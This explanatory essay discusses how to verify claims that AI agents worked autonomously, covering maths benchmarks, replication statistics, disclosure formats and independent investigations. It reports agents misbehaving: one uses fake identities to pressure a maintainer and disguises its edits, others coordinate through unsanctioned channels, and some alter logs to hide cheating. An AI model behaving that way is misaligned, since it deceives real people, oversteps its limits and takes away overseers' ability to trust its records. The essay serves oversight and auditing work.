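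However, most of those tokens are reasoning, and a dishonest company could bill for reasoning that never happened. The final answers were at most 12 pages each. At roughly 800 tokens a page, ten answers of that length come to 96,000 tokens, or 1.1 tokens a second over 24 hours, which one typist could just about manage.

Solving the problems would be harder. ChatGPT took an average of 39 minutes on each of the nine. It solved problem 1, which had taken its contributors several days, although a referee thought a specialist who knew the right papers could do it in a few hours. ProofCouncil's 23-hour run solved problem 5, which had taken its contributors four to five weeks. Its proof also used a different approach from the contributors' unpublished one, so a leaked copy of their solution wouldn't explain it.

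None of this rules out a short hint. Problem 7 was whether a certain geometric object is always contractible, meaning it can shrink continuously to a point. The answer is no, so an employee could have helped just by typing "look for a counterexample", and those few extra tokens would barely have changed the bill.

But the employee would have needed to know something useful. Anyone could have looked up the proof in the Fermat run and passed on a step, but the First Proof solutions were secret until after the test, so a helper would have had to find the right idea within hours. The results on Problem 3 suggest that nobody did. The referees found that ProofCouncil, the UCLA system and ChatGPT had all missed what the problem's contributors considered the most important step, which was noticing a connection to a known conjecture about sums of numbers.

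Organizers could make secret help harder by using accounts that the model companies don't recognize. Recomputing the model's outputs or attesting the software on the company's servers would make it harder still. An open-weight model can run without any involvement from its developer. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists Kimi K3 as "self-served", so the model didn't depend on the servers of its developer, Moonshot AI, though whoever hosted it could still have changed its inputs.

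The only entrant whose servers weren't run by a model company solved nothing. A weaker model is a better explanation for this than cheating by the other entrants. The referees, who didn't know which system had written the answers, judged the entrant generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025.

### Unsanctioned actions in a British government test

Independent runs can also catch agents doing things nobody wanted. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing seven models on simulated computer networks. On 28 July its security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They discovered that an agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub.

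AISI stopped the tests within an hour of the alert and then reviewed all 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 researched the open-source project's maintainers, then created fake identities to press one of them to approve its code. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI called this its clearest example of sustained, potentially deceptive behavior by an agent against a real person without specific instructions to deceive.

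The 43 runs weren't independent of one another, so the 9 in which Mythos 5 did this don't show that it does this 21% of the time. One agent left messages on GitHub offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to a single line of activity.

Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that some commentators wondered if the incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' new tools. That is harder to believe here than at Hugging Face, because the developers weren't operating the agents and a government body, AISI, found the behavior. AISI does have some interest in finding dangerous behavior, since it exists to do so, but it also published details that reflect badly on itself. It had no monitoring built to watch the test as it ran, and it admits it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as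 models improved.

The tests don't replicate the Hugging Face attack. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, and none of them broke out of its sandbox. AISI also hadn't told them what was off limits online, whereas OpenAI had told its agents to use only the intended flaw. Some of AISI's prompts contained an error that led the agent to think it couldn't solve the task within the rules, but other agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve their task properly.

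In both cases, though, agents given hard hacking tasks went after real outside targets and cooperated through channels that nobody had set up for them. AISI's tests show that this can happen when the developer's staff aren't operating the agents, which makes OpenAI's account of the July attack more plausible.

OpenAI published its own post, "Third-party cyber evaluation involving OpenAI models", on 4 August, the same day as AISI's report. Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code* lists the post and quotes Irregular, a company that evaluates models, as saying that recent discoveries had pushed the industry to investigate such incidents more deeply. AISI says it is still investigating with OpenAI and Anthropic. It also plans an independent review by METR, which would let outsiders check AISI's records.

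### When outsiders can't repeat a result

A failed replication counts against a claim only if the test would probably have succeeded had the claim been true. Rare events often fail to recur by chance. Suppose an agent really does something in 1% of runs, and outsiders run it 100 times:

$$P(\text{it never happens}) = (1 - 0.01)^{100} \approx 0.37$$

Suppose an agent is claimed to produce some event in 1% of runs, and outsiders run it 100 times. If the claim is true, there is still about a 37% chance that they never see the event. A reader who had given the claim a 50% chance should lower that to about 27% after such a failure, assuming that the event never happens if the claim is false. The outsiders would need 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the event at least once.

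The same caution applies to the five models that never misbehaved in AISI's tests. They had 44 runs between them, or about nine each. A model that misbehaved in a quarter of its runs would still have about an 8% chance of not misbehaving in any of nine runs.

Success rates can be low even for impressive results. In October 2026 OpenAI published full or partial solutions to 372 open mathematical problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems and that 63% of the 372 results were full solutions. The model therefore fully solved about 6% of the problems it was given. If outsiders had tried the same model on ten of the 4,000 problems chosen at random, they would have had about a 55% chance of getting no full solutions. They would also have struggled to match OpenAI's setup, because the company released its prompts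 for only ten of the results.

A small budget can have the same effect. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gave five models 68 open conjectures with a limit of $300 per attempt. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other four resolved none. GPT-6 Astra's remaining 66 attempts ended when the money ran out, so they don't show that it can't solve those problems.

One run shows how much the spending limit mattered. The testers had underestimated the model's price, so it could spend more than they intended, and it disproved another conjecture for $405. They didn't count that result because it was over the limit. The difference in resources would be far larger for a university team trying to reproduce OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which involved about 10,000 agents at once. If the team tried with ten agents and failed, it would learn very little about whether OpenAI's staff had helped.

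If the original model is unreleased, outsiders usually have to test a public one, and its failure may show only that it is weaker than the original. But a developer can let outsiders test a model before release, as OpenAI did for *FrontierMath Erdős*, and AISI has tested models in configurations that customers couldn't buy. A company may have good security reasons to refuse such access, but it can't expect the public to treat its claim as independently confirmed if it does.

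Changing the conditions of a run can matter more than any of this. The agents that attacked Hugging Face recruited one another through a shared server. If outsiders ran the same model one agent at a time, each on its own server, the attack might never recur, however many times they ran it. A fair repeat would need hundreds of agents, a shared server with similar flaws and a target whose owner had agreed to the attack.

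## How to document human involvement

Outsiders can't repeat most of the runs that companies announce, so readers depend on the companies' own accounts of how their staff were involved. Researchers and conferences have tried interaction cards, autonomy levels, full transcripts and checklists. These formats record different parts of the human contribution, and most leave out selection.

Current announcements tend to give little detail about methods. In *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving*, Ding (2026) used statistical models of wording to score public accounts of AI results on 11 mathematical problems and mathematicians' papers on the same problems. The AI accounts put more emphasis on having solved the problem, but scored 1.18 standard deviations lower on explaining methods and 0.72 lower on stating assumptions and limits. Word patterns are a crude measure, the sample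 is small, and Ding didn't look specifically for human help. Still, an account that barely describes the method is unlikely to explain which parts of the work were done by people and which by the AI.

### The interaction card

The Google DeepMind team behind the mathematics agent Aletheia devised the human-AI interaction card. It presents a project as a series of exchanges, each labeled "human" or with the name of an AI system, and ends with a link to the raw prompts and outputs. The card for First Proof's first round has five entries.

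| Entry | Source | What it establishes | What a reader still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with the problems pasted in verbatim | Human | The problem statements contained no added hints | How people built and tuned the harness |
| Response | Aletheia | An AI system wrote the solutions | How many times it tried |
| Verification and extraction prompt | Human | People supplied a further instruction | Whether they wrote it before seeing the solutions |
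| Response | Gemini 3 Deep Think | Another model produced the final text | How much that model changed |
| Link to prompts and outputs | | The exact wording | Whether the files are complete |

*Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* provides most of this missing information in its main text. The team set the verification prompt in advance, and the model that received it rejected one answer and revised two others. The team ran two versions of Aletheia on every problem and chose a preferred answer to each, a choice that "admittedly draws upon our own expertise". According to most of the experts consulted, one version solved four problems and the other five. The published score of six comes from the team's choice between the two versions' answers to each problem.

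The card has no entry for people choosing between the answers, although their choice added one or two problems to the score. The paper's statement that there was no human intervention in generating the solutions is still accurate, because people chose after the solutions were generated. But a reader who saw only the card would think that one agent had solved six problems in one attempt.

Cards for longer collaborations have to leave out more. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026) includes a card for work that grew out of Erdős problem 1051. Aletheia solved the original problem. Mathematicians then proved a more general version and asked for a "meaningful, interesting generalization". Gemini 3 Deep Think proposed one without a rigorous argument, and the mathematicians extended it and proved it. The card helps readers see who had which idea, but the paper elsewhere calls the same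 interaction "too messy to replicate exactly", so the card's five entries are a summary by people who took part. For another project, a footnote discloses that other models received the same prompt and produced nothing the mathematicians found useful, but that project's card doesn't include those attempts.

The paper suggests that when the AI's part was essential, authors should publish at least the most important prompts and outputs, the ones containing the AI's new insights. That rule documents the AI's contribution better than the human's, because a message the authors consider unimportant could contain a decisive hint. To support a claim of autonomy, authors should publish every human message. These messages are usually a tiny part of the record.

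### Autonomy levels

*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* also proposes a label made of a letter and a number. H means people produced the core mathematics, C means people and AI both contributed something essential, and A means the AI produced the core "without any essential human intervention". The number rates the result's mathematical significance, from 0 for negligible novelty to 4 for a landmark breakthrough. The team rates one of its papers A2, meaning essentially autonomous and good enough for a research journal, but rates four of its Erdős solutions only A0. Separate ratings are useful because the headline "AI solves open problem" can be accurate even when the result has negligible novelty.

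The authors decide what counts as "essential", which weakens the label. The team rates its Erdős solutions A even though people corrected minor inaccuracies in some of them. The label also omits failures, so readers can't tell from an A on one solution how often the system failed on other problems. The team gave Aletheia 700 Erdős problems, and only 13 of its answers correctly addressed the question Erdős had meant to ask.

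Both companies and researchers can be tempted to exaggerate an AI's autonomy. According to *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, mathematicians now have an incentive to overstate the AI's part in their own work because it brings publicity.

Other researchers have proposed their own scales. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) grades systems from 0 to 5 by how much people intervene, and cautions that the levels don't measure scientific merit. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) also tracks who has the authority to validate a result. The same number can mean different things on these scales.

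| Scale | Level 4 | Role left to people |
|---|---|---|
| Zimmer and colleagues | Research associate (top level) | Inspect reports, adjust priorities, refine the plan |
| *ZGCM-1*, for experiments | High autonomy (one below the top) | Set objectives and resource limits |
| *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* | Research-programme autonomy (one below the top) | Define a broad domain |
| *AutoResearch AI* | AI-autonomous research (top level) | None in control, execution or validation |

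The same run can also get very different ratings on two scales. In OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort, the agents produced the mathematics, which suggests an A on DeepMind's scale. But staff moved agents between problems and passed insights from group to group. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* assigns Level 2 to systems that need substantial human "selection, information transfer or approval", which describes the effort fairly well.

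A list of the decisions the agent passed to people is more informative than any of these numbers. Level 3 of *ZGCM-1*'s scale for experiments is close to such a list, and readers can check a run against it. At that level, the AI designs and monitors routine experiments but refers major failures, budget changes and consequential interpretations to a person.

### Transcripts, checklists and precise sentences

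First Proof's organizers invited the public to try a separate set of problems in June 2026. *First Proof Second Batch* asks entrants for a full transcript showing exactly what people contributed and a report of the resources used, such as the number of tokens or their cost. The organizers said they would not formally verify autonomy or correctness.

The resource record can show what a proof cost and also help reveal attempts missing from the transcript. If an entrant's bill covers 20 million tokens and the transcript accounts for 1 million, the entrant probably made other attempts. This check works only if the record covers the whole project. The request doesn't specify that, so an entrant could honestly report the cost of the successful run alone.

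Conferences have mostly asked about the AI's share. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, required authors to disclose any use of language models in papers for its 2026 edition. Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with an AI as first author, used a more detailed checklist in which authors picked one of four categories for each stage of the research, from the hypothesis to the writing. The highest category was for work in which AI did more than 95%, but it still allowed people to prompt the AI and give high-level guidance. It also has the same problem as Anthropic's "80 to 90 percent" for the GTG-1002 hacking campaign, because the percentage depends on what is counted.

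A carefully worded sentence can document human involvement better than a percentage. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes Aria, a team of agents that proved 4,257 lemmas about a framework for checking software in about 380 hours, or 16 days. According to the paper, nobody inspected a goal, wrote a proof step or restarted the run by hand between launch and the last completed proof, and "the only human action it required was starting it". The claim specifies the period it covers and what people didn't do during it, so a reader could check it against a log. To judge it fully, a reader would also want to know how many earlier runs failed while people were developing the system.

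### A one-page run report

A developer could combine the useful parts of these formats on one page. The example below documents an invented run in which an agent spent three days translating a company's billing program from COBOL, an old programming language, into Java.

| Field | Entry for the invented run |
|---|---|
| Exact claim | An agent translated a 40,000-line program in 72 hours, and the result passed all 1,200 tests |
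| Setup | Staff chose the program, wrote the instructions and tests, built the harness and set a $6,000 limit. The agent started with the old code and its manual |
| Every human message | Hour 19: "Keep going." Hour 41: "The failing invoices are all from leap years." |
| Approvals and restarts | Hour 5: an engineer approved the installation of one software package. Hour 30: the harness restarted the agent after a crash, with no new instructions |
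| Runs and failures | Six runs with this setup. One passed all the tests and five ran out of money. Staff sent no messages in those five |
| Selection | Staff published the only run that passed |
| Edits | An engineer reworded 12 lines of comments afterwards and changed no working code |
| Sandbox channels | A read-only copy of public packages, and a notes folder that two staff accounts could edit. The folder's history shows no staff edits. No internet access |
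| Who holds the logs | The company. An outside auditor received a fingerprint of the log every hour |
| Who attests | The lead engineer, that the list of messages is complete. The auditor, only that the log matches the fingerprints |

The strongest claim this report supports is roughly: "According to the company, in one of six runs an agent translated the program in 72 hours and passed every test, after staff had approved one package, encouraged it once and told it that the failures involved leap years." The company can also claim that the agent wrote all the working code, since the edits changed only comments, but not that it worked for three days without human help.

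Some true statements would still mislead. For example, saying that the agent worked alone for the last 31 hours would omit the leap-year hint it received at the start of that period.

The report also doesn't show whether the hint mattered. If the hint made no difference and exactly one of the six runs was going to succeed anyway, staff picking a run at random would have had a one in six chance of helping that one. But engineers are more likely to help a run that already looks promising, so the success of the run they helped is weaker evidence for the hint's effect than those odds suggest. The company could find out more by repeating the run several times without the hint. A single success would show that the agent can do the job without it, and the number of successes would suggest how often.

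The auditor's fingerprints can't show that the list of messages is complete. The lead engineer has to attest to that, so readers still rely on the company's word for it.

### What outside investigators need

Checking a run report takes access that only the developer can give. In July 2026 METR, the nonprofit whose staff later examined the Hugging Face attack, published a proposal for investigating serious misbehavior by agents. It covers the questions to answer, the access required and how to share the findings, according to METR's *Updates* page. Under the proposal, as described in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, AI companies would log incidents systematically, and independent researchers would lead the investigations of the worst ones or at least review them in depth.

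METR designed the proposal to explain why an agent misbehaved. Most of the access METR asks for would also help determine whether people steered the run.

Investigators need to choose the scope, or at least be free to widen it. A company that sets the dates an investigation covers can leave out the week in which someone gave the agent a hint, without altering any records. METR's questions start with which models took part, under what conditions and with what safeguards. Investigators checking an autonomy claim would also ask what people sent to the agents and when, which is not on METR's list.

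Investigators need the raw data to reconstruct an incident, so METR asks for complete transcripts or the environments in which it happened. To check a claim of autonomy, they would also need the failed runs and the staff access records.

METR wants investigators to interview staff and to run the models themselves. Interviews can uncover help that never passed through the harness, such as one engineer telling another what to put in the next prompt. With access to the model, investigators can repeat a run without a suspect hint, as the billing company should. METR also asks for searches of the training data, and for experiments that remove parts of it to see what changes. Those experiments matter less for steering, but a search could reveal that a model had already seen the solution to a supposedly new problem.

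Finally, investigators need control over what they publish. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report. METR disclosed this at the top of the report and noted that none of its other published reports had needed such approval. A right of approval creates the same problem as publishing the best of 50 runs, because the public never learns of the reports that a company blocked. OpenAI's terms for the August 2026 investigation of the Hugging Face attack fell short of what the investigators would need on scope, model access and publication.

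The law gives outsiders little of this. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most capable models to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. It doesn't require an outside audit. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must document and report serious incidents. The European Commission, whose enforcement powers began in August 2026, can also evaluate these models, appoint independent experts to do so and demand access. These duties concern harm and dangerous behavior, so a company that exaggerates how independently its agent proved a theorem has nothing to report under them. Laws against fraud and false advertising apply instead, but only after the claim is public.

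METR president Chris Painter told a U.S. Senate subcommittee in September that policymakers need reliable information about "what we have actually observed from AI systems" (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). The Decoder reports that METR had by then documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results.

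### Objections to disclosure

Developers may object that transcripts contain trade secrets, since prompts, harness code and a model's raw reasoning can all help a competitor. The human messages usually reveal much less, and a company that can't publish one could still report when it was sent, the sender's role and whether it contained a technical idea.

For the rest, a company can redact the material and let the investigators describe what it removed. After the GPT-5 evaluation, METR's Lucas Sato publicly listed the cuts: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato said none of them had changed METR's conclusions. Wijk and colleagues' report on the Hugging Face attack opens with a similar statement. Such statements are useful, but they cover only what was important to the investigators' conclusions.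 A reader with a different question, such as whether an employee ever messaged an agent, can't be sure that the cuts were irrelevant to it.

Confidential review avoids some of this. An outsider signs a nondisclosure agreement, reads everything and publishes only a verdict, for example that no human message in the run contained a mathematical idea. Companies have accepted arrangements like this. According to The Decoder, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI contributed their most capable internal models and a lot of non-public information to METR's May 2026 Frontier Risk Report.

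Security is a better reason for caution. Transcripts of hacking tests can contain working attacks, and whoever stores them becomes a target. METR (2026) reported two incidents of its own. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed its public systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody got any sensitive information, but it counts both incidents as near misses. Investigators can reduce this risk by reading the transcripts on the developer's premises, as they did at OpenAI, but they then depend on the developer for time and equipment.

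Engineers' privacy is fairly easy to protect, because a published report rarely needs to name them. A consistent label such as "engineer A" lets readers see whether two messages came from the same person, and the auditor can keep the list that matches labels to names. Transcripts of customers' own use are harder to handle, because they may include personal data unrelated to the claim.

The cost depends on how much checking a claim deserves. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and the one at OpenAI used about $400,000 worth of model access in six days, which few academic groups could pay for. The run report is far cheaper. If the harness labels every input with its source from the start, most of the report can be filled in automatically, whereas reconstructing the same facts months later may be impossible.

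The length of transcripts is a real obstacle, but nobody has to read every token to look for steering. An auditor can extract the inputs that came from people, read all of those, and then check a sample of the remaining inputs for false labels. Sampling works better against a habit than against a single hint. Suppose a lab has registered 200 runs, staff gave unreported hints in 20 of them, and an auditor picks 10 runs at random to examine thoroughly:

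$$P(\text{at least one hinted run}) = 1 - \frac{180}{200} \times \frac{179}{199} \times \cdots \times \frac{171}{191} \approx 0.66$$

The auditor has about a two in three chance of picking at least one run in which staff gave a hint. If staff gave a hint in only one run, the chance falls to 5%. So random audits can discourage a lab from routinely helping its agents, but to check a single famous result, the auditor should examine the run that produced it.

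A lab can also deposit its records with an outsider before anyone knows whether they will support its claims. DeepMind's team did a simple version of this in First Proof. It couldn't publish its answers before the official solutions came out, so it emailed them to the organizers 52 minutes before the deadline. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organizers, later confirmed publicly that the answers had existed in time. The deposit rules out copying from the official solutions, though it can't show who wrote the answers. It also preserved two of the team's mistakes, a mislabeled file and a missing one, which the team had to explain in the paper.

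Logs need protection from the agents as well as from staff. Wijk and colleagues found that agents in the Hugging Face attack had altered some action logs they had access to, to try to hide evidence of cheating. The transcripts survived because they came from a different source, which the agents apparently couldn't edit. A lab can protect the record from both staff and agents by sending its logs to an outsider during the run. If it also notifies the outsider each time it starts a run, readers can count the failures.
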